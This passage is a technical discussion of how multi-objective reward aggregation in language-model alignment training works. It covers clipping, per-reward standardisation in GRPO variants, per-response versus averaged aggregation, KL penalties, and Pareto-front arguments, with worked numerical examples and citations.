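The simplest way to make scores non-negative is to replace every negative score with zero. Xiong and Singh did this in a baseline that trained directly on a power mean with p = 0.5, and the baseline performed poorly. They suggest that the gradient vanished because max(r, 0) is flat wherever r is negative. Algorithms such as PPO have the same problem, even though they do not differentiate the reward. If every sampled response to a prompt has a negative harmlessness score, all of those scores become zero, and the clipped scores give training no signal to favour the least harmful response.

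Clipping can even have the opposite effect to the one the developer wanted. Suppose one response scores 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.5 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.9 and −3. Clipping raises both harmlessness scores to zero, so the power mean at p = 0.5 is 0.2 for the first response and 0.225 for the second, and training favours the more harmful one. This power mean puts enormous pressure on a failing objective when its score is just above zero, but clipping removes that pressure once the score falls below zero. With the reward model whose scores ran from −10 to +3, clipping would erase the difference between a harmless response at −1 and the worst response at −10.

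### Normalising each reward before adding

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that response. With several rewards, developers usually add them first and standardise the total, but recent work standardises each reward separately.

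The reward with the largest spread then dominates. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives how strongly each reward correlates with the advantage. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the formula gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98. Their method standardises each reward within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71. They prove that shifting any reward or multiplying it by a positive number then no longer affects the ranking. Because all the responses in a group answer the same prompt, standardising also removes C(x).

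One experiment compared ordinary GRPO with a version that standardises each reward separately. The task was translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a small Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. A separate language model preferred its translations to those of the untrained model only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when each reward was standardised separately.

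Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same approach and then standardise the summed advantages across the whole training batch. They also identify another problem with standardising the total. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses, one of which fails both tests. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other response passes one test or both. Standardising the rewards separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 when it passes both, so passing both is reinforced more strongly than passing one. Some distinctions still disappear. If two of three responses pass only the first test and the third passes only the second, the equally weighted advantages cancel to zero under either method.

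In a tool-calling task, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method. GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8%, and correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. When they left out the division by the standard deviation, none of the outputs had the correct format. In mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Another 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% on AIME competition problems with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. Before training, it had scored 29.8% but exceeded the length limit 91.5% of the time, compared with 6.5% after GDPO. The gains were less consistent in larger models, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on some benchmarks.

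Separate standardisation did not make the weights reliable. The models learned the easy length objective first, and halving its weight barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The new length reward is the product of two pass-or-fail scores, so the total is no longer a weighted sum of the original rewards. This non-linear rule works without adjusting the zeros, because both scores use 0 for failure and 1 for success.

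Later results are mixed. *Two is better than one* (2026) compared standardising each reward before adding them with adding them first, holding everything else fixed. With separate standardisation, a small model reached 73.0% on school mathematics problems and held its performance, while the other version peaked early and then declined. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that GDPO failed with five rewards, and attributes the failure to GDPO diluting the signal from correct answers. Its evidence comes from the logs of a few runs, and the variants tried afterwards also had problems, including one that ran out of memory.

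Standardisation can also magnify trivial differences. If the harmlessness scores in a group all lie between 0.990 and 0.992, dividing by their standard deviation makes them as influential as helpfulness scores between 0.1 and 0.9. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the minimum error in GRPO's update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), researchers gave language-model agents a small extra reward for predictions and varied its size tenfold. Training collapsed every time, because standardising cancelled the coefficient meant to keep the reward small.

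Equal influence also depends on the rewards being uncorrelated. Suppose two of three rewards have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and the third is uncorrelated with both. Under Ichihara and colleagues' formula, the first two each have a correlation of 0.84 with the advantage, and the third has a correlation of 0.47. *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for correlations between rewards, but when combined with GDPO it multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same number, so the imbalance remains.

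Standardising rewards within a group removes each objective's level, which is the most serious drawback for a non-linear rule. Even if every response to a prompt is dangerous, the standardised harmlessness scores average zero, just as the helpfulness scores do. A power mean therefore cannot identify harmlessness as the lagging objective. MO-GRPO and GDPO avoid this problem without solving it, because they add the standardised rewards. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) extends GDPO with factors that depend on how saturated each objective is, which restores some information about levels.

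### Evidence that scores are comparable

Each rule requires scores to be comparable across objectives in a different way. A weighted sum requires an exchange rate, such as how much helpfulness a tenth of a point of harmlessness is worth. Nash welfare with equal weights requires that doubling harmlessness from 0.1 to 0.2 be worth as much as doubling helpfulness from 0.4 to 0.8. The worst-case objective requires that equal scores on different objectives be equally bad at every level.

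A developer could start by tying each score to something observable, such as the share of raters who find a response acceptable on that quality. Raters would label individual responses as acceptable or not, and about half of the responses that score 0.5 for harmlessness should be labeled acceptable. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on such labels have no free constant. These labels need not make the model worse at ranking. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that reducing the squared error of individual scores also lowers an upper bound on the errors in ranking pairs.

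This would still not make 0.5 on harmlessness comparable with 0.5 on helpfulness. A response that half of raters consider dangerous may be much worse than one that half consider unhelpful. To check whether the two scales match, the developer could ask raters to choose between responses with swapped scores, such as (0.5, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.5). If raters split evenly at this and other score levels, the worst-case objective has some support. If most prefer the response with the higher harmlessness score, 0.5 is a worse score for harmlessness than for helpfulness. This check relies on overall judgments, which separate reward models were meant to avoid, but it should need far fewer of them than training a reward model.

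The developer would have to repeat these checks as the policy changes. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task that were about equally accurate on held-out data. On two of the tasks, pairs of models from different pretraining runs gave their top scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. In summarisation, the reward models' rankings diverged further during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Scores that match raters' judgements before training may therefore stop matching them once the policy writes different kinds of responses.

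## Combining the scores of each response or the averages over responses

A reward model scores one response at a time, but training changes a policy, which can give many responses to many prompts. Developers therefore have to decide whether to apply the aggregation function to each response's scores and then average the results, or to average each objective's scores first and then apply the function. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, but for a non-linear function it can change which policy is best.

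### The two orders of aggregation

Write f for the aggregation function. Per-response aggregation applies f to each response's scores and then averages the results:

average of f(r₁(x, y), …, r_m(x, y)).

Aggregation of averages first averages each objective's score over the policy's responses and then applies f once:

f(average of r₁(x, y), …, average of r_m(x, y)).

Researchers who train agents on several rewards had named both orders before anyone applied them to language models. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) distinguishes the expected scalarised return (ESR), which corresponds to per-response aggregation, from the scalarised expected return (SER), which corresponds to aggregation of averages. A return is the total reward from one run of a task, so for a language model it is the reward vector of one response. The survey gives a more extreme version of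 the earlier coin toss. One action leads to (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, another always leads to (1, 1), and f multiplies the two scores. If later rewards are not discounted, the risky action is worth 0 under ESR and 2.25 under SER, while the safe action is worth 1 under both. As *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) observes, two users with the same non-linear function can therefore prefer different policies if one uses ESR and the other uses SER.

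With a weighted sum this cannot happen, because the average of w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ is w₁ times the average of r₁ plus w₂ times the average of r₂. For other functions, Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the difference. A function is concave if its value at any mixture of two reward vectors is at least the same mixture of its values at the two vectors. Jensen's inequality says that for such a function

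average of f(r) ≤ f(average of r).

Power means with p of 1 or less are concave for positive scores, and so is the minimum. With these functions, combining the scores of each response and then averaging the results therefore never gives a policy a higher value than combining its average scores. A per-response value of 0.4 guarantees a value of at least 0.4 from the averages, but a policy that reaches 0.4 on its averages may have a per-response value of zero.

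*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls ESR "naturally risk-aware" because it maximises expected utility. With a power mean, though, this risk-awareness covers only imbalance between objectives. Suppose half of a policy's responses score (0.2, 0.2) and half score (0.8, 0.8). Every power mean gives this policy 0.5, whether applied before or after averaging over responses, the same as a policy that always scores (0.5, 0.5). A developer who also wants consistent quality could average the logarithm of each response's aggregate. Taking the logarithm after aggregating the averages would not change which policy is best, at least without a KL penalty, because the policy with the highest aggregate also has the highest logarithm.

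### A prompt with three possible responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, scored for helpfulness and harmlessness. Response A scores (1, 0), B scores (0.4, 0.4) and C scores (0, 1). Ignoring the KL penalty for now, four policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Average scores | Average of the worst scores | Worst of the average scores | Equally weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
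| Always A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always B | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always C | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A or C, by coin flip | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To check that no other policy does better, let a, b and c be the probabilities of responses A, B and C. The worst score of each response is 0 for A and C and 0.4 for B, so the average of these worst scores is 0.4b. This is largest when b = 1, so the best policy always gives B.

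If a policy gives responses A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, its average helpfulness is a + 0.4b and its average harmlessness is c + 0.4b. These add up to 1 − 0.2b, so the lower average can be at most half of that, or 0.5 − 0.1b. This limit is highest when b is zero, and the policy reaches it by flipping a coin between A and C, so the coin flip maximizes the lower average.

B never has the highest weighted sum. If helpfulness has weight w, A scores w and C scores 1 − w, so at least one of them scores 0.5 or more, while B always scores 0.4. B falls below the average of A and C, whereas in the earlier example of a borderline request, the careful partial answer scored (2, 2), above its two rivals' average of (1.5, 1.5).

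Always giving B is not Pareto optimal, since the coin flip has higher averages on both objectives. Xiong and Singh remark that aggregation yields Pareto optimality when rewards are positive. This is true when choosing between single responses, and when choosing between policies by aggregating their averages. But aggregating the scores of each response can select a policy with a lower average on every objective than another policy. The result in the example stays the same if the zeros are replaced with 0.01, which makes all the rewards positive.

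### When the coin flip is acceptable

Suppose A is a dangerous answer, such as working instructions for a weapon, and C is a bare refusal. Under the coin-flip policy, half of the people who ask get the instructions. Anyone who asks five times has a 97% chance of getting them at least once. The refusals do not undo the harm of giving out the instructions, and nobody receives a response that scores (0.5, 0.5).

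*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* recommends SER when the same user runs a policy many times and the rewards accumulate, and ESR when each run serves a different user. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the example of a commuter. Averages matter if the employer is flexible, because early arrivals can make up for late ones, but each journey matters separately if the employer fines every late arrival. The guide also rules out any dam-control policy that might flood a nearby town by draining the reservoir, however good the policy's other outcomes are.

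A public chatbot mostly serves different people, which favours combining the scores of each response. Combining the averages suits milder trade-offs for a regular user. For example, someone who reads a daily news summary might be happy with a funny one on some days and a short one on others, and might even prefer that to one that is always slightly funny and slightly short.

However, there is a serious argument for the coin flip. Suppose the harmlessness score is one minus the chance that a response leads to an injury. Among 1,000 users, always giving B would lead to about 600 injuries, and the coin flip to about 500. The coin flip would also be more helpful on average. One possible justification for still choosing B is that the score understates how much worse A is than B, but then the developer should correct the harmlessness scale. Another is that each quality is worth little without the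 other, as when a harmless response is useless unless it also helps.

If B's harmlessness score of 0.4 is low enough to be dangerous, the developer probably wants C. Neither worst-case rule would choose C, as with the earlier nerve-agent request.

### Averaging over prompts

A policy also answers many prompts, which adds a third level. The developer can apply f to each response, to the average scores for each prompt, or to the average scores over all prompts. When f is concave, Jensen's inequality puts the three values in that order, from lowest to highest. Averaging more scores before applying f lets more outcomes compensate for one another. With averages over all prompts, even a policy that never randomises can offset a dangerous answer to one prompt by refusing another.

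Averaging each objective over all responses before combining them can hide failures on rare prompts. Suppose 99% of prompts are ordinary, and the policy's responses to them score 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.98 for harmlessness. The other 1% are dangerous requests, on which the policy scores 0.9 and 0.05. The averages over all prompts are 0.801 and 0.971, so helpfulness appears to be the weaker objective. If the policy learned to refuse the dangerous requests, scoring 0.1 and 0.95 on them, the lower average would fall from 0.801 to 0.793. Training the policy to maximize the lower average would therefore discourage these refusals.

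Applying the minimum to each response reverses this, but the aggregate rises only from 0.7925 to 0.793 when the policy learns to refuse. The gain is tiny because only 1% of prompts are dangerous and the refusals also score low. The developer still needs to include more dangerous prompts in training or give them more weight.

Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence of such compensation. It trains a cost model that gives positive scores to unsafe responses and negative scores to safe ones, then maximises average helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, describe a problem they call "safety compensation". If one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero although the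 second response is unsafe.

Their method, RePO, penalises the average of max(cost, 0), so a very safe response can't offset an unsafe one. This clipping removes differences among safe responses, unlike the clipping of negative rewards described earlier, which removed differences among bad ones. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint made it no safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

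In a comparison of fully trained models based on Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF brought the average cost down to −12.50, but 9.4% of its responses were still unsafe according to the cost model. With RePO the share was 3.9%, and helpfulness rose slightly. The same cost model had guided the training, so these figures may overstate the safety of both methods. In a separate evaluation, GPT-4 judged 51% of Safe RLHF's responses and 72% of RePO's to be safe. Some of RePO's advantage may come from a heavier penalty, because its penalty coefficient can only grow during training, whereas Safe RLHF can reduce its own once the average cost is low enough.

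*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a different weakness of Safe RLHF, which is that the trained model isn't guaranteed to meet its constraint. The paper provides a probabilistic guarantee, but only for the average cost, so low-cost responses can still offset high-cost ones.

Other methods use the distribution of scores. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes risk-averse RLHF as maximising the average reward of the worst fraction of responses to each prompt. Applied to harmlessness with the worst half of responses, it would give the coin flip between A and C a score of 0 instead of 0.5. But it selects the worst responses to each prompt separately, so a rare dangerous prompt gains no extra weight.

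*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) pools the costs from all prompts. Ideally, the new policy's cost would be no higher than the reference policy's at any quantile, including among the worst 1% of responses. The constraint used in training is looser. It adds up the improvements at quantiles where the new policy is better and ignores quantiles where it is worse, so a policy could satisfy it through large gains on mild cases even if its worst responses have higher costs than the reference policy's. The paper also describes a version that reduces this risk by giving more weight to the highest costs.

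### Levels used by existing methods

In most reinforcement learning, ESR is harder to optimise than aggregation of averages. Many algorithms split a return into current and future rewards, and a non-linear function of a sum cannot be split this way. Language-model training usually avoids this problem because the reward arrives once the response is complete. Lu and Jiang therefore treat a whole response as one action, so PPO or GRPO can use the response's aggregate as an ordinary reward. If the averages are aggregated instead, the value of a more harmless response depends on how harmless the policy's other responses are.

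Lu and Jiang define their combined score for each response and then average it over responses and prompts. Five of the nine algorithms they test combine rewards. The other four combine the gradients of the objectives' averages, so they are closer to aggregating averages.

Xiong and Singh use both orders. They introduce the power mean for a single response's scores, but apply their target set, the reward vectors whose aggregate reaches a chosen level, to a policy's expected rewards. They also judge a baseline trained on the per-response power mean by the distance from its average scores to the target set. If no scores were negative, Jensen's inequality would ensure that the power mean of the baseline's average scores was at least as high as its average per-response power mean. But the baseline is trained on clipped scores, and its true averages can be much lower than the clipped ones.

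*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) treats each reward as the preferences of one party, such as an individual or a stakeholder group. Xiong and Singh describe this work as combining the rewards into a new reward and optimising that. However, the revised version of the paper averages each party's reward over prompts and responses before applying the utilitarian, Nash or worst-case function. When choosing a policy for these functions, it considers only deterministic policies. Its introductory example resembles the one above, except that the compromise gives both parties 0.5. A coin flip between the extremes would give them the same averages, so if randomised policies were allowed, the coin flip and the compromise would be equally good under the worst-case objective.

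The table also includes MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024), a worst-case method for groups of people, in the form that Xiong and Singh give.

| Method | Where the method applies its non-linear rule or constraint | Where the KL penalty enters |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No non-linear rule; all levels agree | Subtracted from the total |
| Lu and Jiang's formal analysis | Each response | Limits each step away from the current policy, not the reference policy |
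| Power-mean baseline in Xiong and Singh | Each response | Subtracted after aggregation |
| Target set in Xiong and Singh | Averages over prompts and responses | Subtracted from each objective's average before aggregation |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Each group's average | Subtracted from the worst average |
| Zhong and colleagues | Each party's average | No penalty in the welfare objective |
| Safe RLHF | Average cost | Subtracted from average helpfulness |
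| RePO, by Peng and colleagues | Each response's cost | Subtracted from average helpfulness |
| Risk-averse RLHF | Worst fraction of responses to each prompt | Part of each response's reward |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Distribution of costs over all prompts and responses | Subtracted from average helpfulness |

### The position of the KL penalty

With per-response aggregation, the aggregate f(r) replaces the single reward r in the standard objective, so the exact solution from the first section still applies with the same substitution. In the example above, if A, B and C are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 0.1, using the per-response worst case as the aggregate gives B a probability of 96%.

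When aggregating averages, the developer can subtract the penalty from each objective's average before applying f, as Xiong and Singh do, or from the aggregate afterwards. Both options give the same result for the worst-case objective, because subtracting the same amount from every average lowers the minimum by that amount. In the example, the best policy then gives A and C 42% each and B 16%, as it would with an equally weighted sum.

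With Nash welfare, the result depends on whether the penalty is subtracted before or after aggregation. Suppose the averages are 0.9 and 0.3 and the penalty is 0.1. Subtracting the penalty first gives net scores of 0.8 and 0.2 and an aggregate of 0.40, while subtracting it afterwards gives 0.42. At these net scores, the objectives have marginal weights of 0.25 and 1. A small increase in the penalty reduces both net scores, so it lowers the aggregate by 1.25 times its own size. The penalty's weight therefore equals the total weight on the rewards, and each small step of training makes the same trade-off as a weighted sum with the original β. Subtracting the penalty afterwards fixes its weight at 1, so it becomes weaker relative to the rewards as the scores become more unequal.

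Subtracting the penalty first can also make a net score negative, and the power mean is then undefined. Xiong and Singh link their target set to maximising a power mean only for policies whose net scores are all non-negative.

In risk-averse RLHF, the penalty helps determine which responses count as the worst. A response can fall into the worst fraction because its reward is low or because it is much more likely under the policy than under the reference policy.

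## Whether a weighted sum can reach the same policies

A language model chooses its responses at random, so for rules that aggregate average scores, it is mostly wrong to say that a weighted sum misses some Pareto optimal policies whatever the weights. Papers often justify non-linear aggregation with this claim. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that a weighted sum with fixed weights "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". Xiong and Singh write that linear aggregation "rules out policies that favor specific objectives such as the worst one".

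### Why weighted sums skip a dent

With two objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its two scores. All the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. Maximising the weighted sum means moving this line outwards as far as possible while it still touches a reachable point.

If the front bulges outwards everywhere, each point on it maximises a weighted sum for some choice of weights. If the front has a dent, no weighted sum selects a point inside the dent, because some point on the rim always scores higher. Suppose the front is √h + √s = 1, where h is helpfulness and s is harmlessness. It runs from (1, 0) through (0.25, 0.25) to (0, 1). With weights of 0.5 each, the middle point scores 0.25 and the ends score 0.5. One of the ends also beats the middle point under any other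 weights, so no weighted sum selects the middle point, although the worst-case objective does.

Mathematicians call a front that bulges outwards convex, and one with a dent non-convex. Lin and colleagues give the general result that a weighted sum misses every solution on the non-convex parts of a front.

Some reinforcement learning problems have non-convex fronts. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present *GraphAllocBench*, a set of test problems in which an agent divides a city's resources between competing demands. The resources come in whole units, the agent acts deterministically during evaluation, and some of the fronts are non-convex by design. Jiang and colleagues approximate those fronts with smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation instead of a weighted sum.

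### Why mixing policies removes the dents

Any two policies can be mixed into a third that, for each prompt, follows the first with probability α and the second otherwise. Its average score on each objective is α times the first policy's average plus (1 − α) times the second's. On the dented front above, an even mixture of the two ends scores (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both objectives than (0.25, 0.25). The point (0.25, 0.25) is therefore no longer Pareto optimal once policies can be mixed.

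The KL penalty strengthens this argument. A mixture of two policies has a KL divergence from the reference policy that is at most the average of their divergences, weighted in the same proportions. For example, suppose the reference policy answers a request half the time and refuses half the time. A policy that always answers and one that always refuses each have a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. An even mixture of the two is the reference policy, so its divergence is zero. If an answer scores (1, 0), a refusal scores (0, 1) and β = 0.1, the penalised scores are (0.931, −0.069) for always answering and (−0.069, 0.931) for always refusing. The mixture scores (0.5, 0.5), which is higher on both objectives than their average of (0.431, 0.431).

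Each objective's average reward minus the penalty is therefore a concave function of the policy. For any point on the straight line between two policies' penalised scores, some mixture of the two policies scores at least as high on every objective, so the Pareto front does not curve inward.

The remaining step is to find the weights for a given Pareto optimal policy. The set of all score vectors that some policy matches or exceeds is convex, and the given policy's scores lie on its edge. By the supporting hyperplane theorem, a straight line (or a plane, with three objectives) passes through that point with the whole set on one side. The coefficients of the line are the weights. None can be negative, because the set contains arbitrarily low scores, which a negative weight would turn into arbitrarily high sums. The policy maximises the sum with these weights, which can be rescaled to add up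 to one.

With a KL penalty, each weighted sum has exactly one best policy, which is the weighted product of single-objective policies from the first section. Every Pareto optimal policy is therefore such a product. In principle, a developer could reach the whole Pareto front by training one policy per objective and varying the weights in the product.

Zhong and colleagues prove a version of this result for Panacea, a single model that takes the weights as an input. Panacea places the weights inside small trainable matrices added to the model's layers, and it trains on randomly drawn weights. Their Theorem 4.1 states that Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front, with either a weighted sum or Tchebycheff scalarisation, under two assumptions:

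1. For any weights, the model can reach the maximum of the corresponding aggregate.
2. The model can represent every probability distribution over responses.

For the weighted sum, the second assumption ensures that the model can represent any mixture of two policies. The proof then shows that the set of reachable scores is convex and uses the supporting hyperplane theorem to find weights for each Pareto optimal point. Finally, it handles the random weights by contradiction. If training missed the best policy for more than a negligible share of them, the average objective could still rise, which the first assumption rules out. The proof for the Tchebycheff case relies on an older theorem that doesn't need convexity.

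One step of the proof is wrong as written, because a mixture's penalised scores don't always equal the average of the two policies' scores. In the example above they are higher, at 0.5 instead of 0.431. The argument still holds for RLHF, since it only requires the mixture's scores to be at least as high as the average. The proof also covers DPO, but the same correction doesn't work there because DPO's objective is not concave in the policy.

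Zhong and colleagues call both assumptions easy to satisfy. That seems optimistic for the first, which requires training to find the best policy for every set of weights. Their experiments are still consistent with the theorem. When they trained Panacea for helpfulness and harmlessness on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the fronts were smooth and bulged outwards for all three random seeds.

The result also holds for some tasks with many steps. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) studies KL-penalised problems that are not convex in the policy, and makes them convex by rewriting them in terms of how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there. Every Pareto optimal policy then maximises some weighted sum, provided the policy visits every situation often enough.

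### How a non-linear rule chooses the weights

Every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum, so the policy that a non-linear rule selects from the average scores does too. The rule determines those weights.

Let f be a smooth, increasing aggregation function, such as Nash welfare for positive scores. Suppose a policy with penalised average scores v* = (v₁*, …, v_m*) maximises f, and let gᵢ be the rate at which f rises with score i at that point. Then the policy also maximises

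g₁v₁ + … + g_m v_m.

To see why, suppose another policy made this sum higher. Mixing in a little of that policy would move the scores at least a small step towards its scores. Close to v*, the rates gᵢ determine how f changes, so the step would raise f. But f is already at its maximum there, so no such policy exists.

Conversely, if f is also concave, a policy that maximises the weighted sum given by its own rates also maximises f. For power means, these rates are the marginal weights derived earlier, rescaled to add up to one.

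Suppose the penalised scores can reach the front h² + (2s)² = 1, where h and s are not negative. The highest possible score is 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness. Power means with equal weights select these points:

| Rule | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weights that select the same point in a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (equal weights) | 0.894 | 0.224 | (0.50, 0.50) |
| p = 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.311 | (0.39, 0.61) |
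| p = 0 (Nash welfare) | 0.707 | 0.354 | (0.33, 0.67) |
| p = −1 | 0.622 | 0.392 | (0.28, 0.72) |
| p = −∞ (worst case) | 0.447 | 0.447 | (0.20, 0.80) |

Nash welfare is 0.5 at (0.707, 0.354). Its marginal weights there are 0.5 × 0.5/0.707 = 0.354 for helpfulness and 0.5 × 0.5/0.354 = 0.707 for harmlessness, or (1/3, 2/3) after rescaling. A weighted sum with those weights is highest at the same point. The minimum of the two scores has a kink where they are equal, so its marginal weights are undefined there. The weights (0.2, 0.8) come instead from the slope of the front at (0.447, 0.447).

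A developer who uses a weighted sum can therefore reach all five policies. The developer would have to find the weights by trial, whereas under the non-linear rule the shape of the front determines them. Part of the difference between the rules also comes from the units of the scores. Doubling every harmlessness score turns this front into a quarter circle, and equal weights then select the same policy as Nash welfare.

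The matching weighted sum keeps the original β here because each score already includes the KL penalty. If the developer subtracts the penalty after aggregating, the matching β usually changes. For example, maximising Nash welfare with the penalty subtracted afterwards might give average rewards of 0.9 and 0.3. The marginal weights then add up to 1.155, so the same policy maximises a weighted sum with weights (0.25, 0.75) and a β about 13% lower.

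### Where the equivalence fails

The argument concerns average scores, so it does not cover per-response aggregation. In the earlier example, the three responses scored (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) and were equally likely under the reference policy. Scoring each response by its worst objective gave the middle one a probability of 96%. No weighted sum can give it more than a third, whatever the weights and β, because the average weighted score of the other two is always higher than its own. A developer who wants such a response needs a non-linear rule or another reward that favours it.

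Limited model capacity is another exception. Two networks can each represent a different policy when no single network of the same size can represent an exact mixture of the two. A developer could store both networks and choose between them at random, but the front for a single network might have dents. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next token, also rules out mixing. In deep multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, Lin and colleagues cite a result by Hu and colleagues (2023) that weighted sums do not explore the whole front. They add that many methods that adjust each training step to help every task have not significantly outperformed a well-tuned weighted sum.

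The smooth fronts in the Panacea experiments suggest that capacity was not a serious limit, at least with two objectives. But they don't rule out dents in the fronts, because a weighted sum would have missed any policies in a dent.

Training can also stop before it reaches the best policy. Zhong and colleagues found that Panacea produced a better front than 11 models, each trained separately for one set of weights. No model can score higher on a weighted sum than one that has fully maximised it, so the separate models may have stopped short of their maximum. The comparison used reward-model scores without the KL penalty, so Panacea may also have moved further from the reference policy. In the GDPO experiments described earlier, halving the weight on response length barely changed how often a model exceeded the length limit. Ordinary training may therefore never reach a policy even when a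 suitable set of weights selects it.

### Flat stretches of the front

A front without dents can still contain straight stretches, and these make a weighted sum hard to control. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Every mixture of the two lies on the straight line between them. With equal weights, all the mixtures have the same weighted sum, so the optimiser might return any of them. With any other weights, the best policy only ever takes one of the two actions.

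Tchebycheff scalarisation can select each mixture separately. If the ideal point is (0.8, 0.8), equal weights give (0.5, 0.5). Weights of (2/3, 1/3) give (0.6, 0.4), where the first objective's shortfall is half the second's.

Qiu and colleagues compared three ways of finding Pareto optimal policies: the weighted sum, Tchebycheff scalarisation and the Pareto suboptimality gap. The gap is roughly the smallest amount that must be added to each of a policy's scores so that no other policy dominates it.

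| Method | Stochastic policies | Deterministic policies | Control through weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Finds every Pareto optimal policy | Can miss some | Fails on flat stretches |
| Pareto suboptimality gap | Zero for every Pareto optimal policy | Zero for every Pareto optimal policy | None |
| Tchebycheff scalarisation | Finds every Pareto optimal policy | Finds every Pareto optimal policy | Can select each point |

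The gap and Tchebycheff scalarisation can also accept policies that are only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy improves every objective. For instance, a policy that scores (0.8, 0.2) is still weakly Pareto optimal when one that scores (0.8, 0.7) is available, because the second policy is no better on the first objective. Qiu and colleagues favour Tchebycheff scalarisation for its control over the result, and they show that the smooth version can distinguish Pareto optimal policies from weakly Pareto optimal ones.

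That comparison does not include a KL penalty. Adding one gives each set of weights a single best policy, so exact ties disappear, but if the penalty is weak, the best policy is still very sensitive to the weights. Suppose the two actions above are equally likely under the reference policy. At β = 0.01, raising the weight on the first objective from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the probability of the action that favours it from 50% to 77%. At β = 0.1, the same change raises it only to 53%.

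### The two claims about linear aggregation

Lu and colleagues correctly argue on geometric grounds that a weighted sum misses the non-convex parts of a front. But they infer that language models have such fronts because the scores are a non-convex function of the model's parameters, and that conclusion does not follow.

Average scores that are not concave in a policy's parameters don't necessarily put a dent in the Pareto front, because the front's shape depends on which average scores the policy can reach. For example, a policy with a single parameter θ might answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)) and otherwise refuse. If an answer scores (1, 0) and a refusal scores (0, 1), both average scores are S-shaped functions of θ, so neither is concave, but the front is the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

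Lu and colleagues propose changing the weights during training and compare their methods with three fixed sets of weights. Better results than those three may show that changing the weights trains a model faster or more reliably, but they don't show that every fixed set would do worse.

The statement by Xiong and Singh is true if the weights are fixed in advance. Equal weights on the front above give a harmlessness score of only 0.224, and the weights do not adjust to raise the weaker objective. The statement is also true of the per-response power mean at the start of their paper. But their method applies the power mean to penalised averages, and for those a suitable weighted sum can favour the worst objective.

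Their algorithms depend on this. The theoretical version solves a series of weighted sums and returns a mixture of the resulting policies. The practical version averages the weights it finds and uses them in MOD, so its final policy is also a product for one set of weights. Their experiments therefore compare weights adapted to a target with weights fixed beforehand. A linear baseline with tuned weights would have been a stronger test.

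### What a stated welfare function still offers

A developer can use a welfare function to set a target before knowing the Pareto front. In the example above, the weights (0.2, 0.8) can't be derived from the worst-case objective alone, because they depend on how much helpfulness the model must give up for a little more harmlessness. With two objectives, a developer can find the weights by trying values in steps of 0.1, but with ten, even steps of 0.25 give 715 combinations, the number that Zhong and colleagues used to evaluate Panacea.

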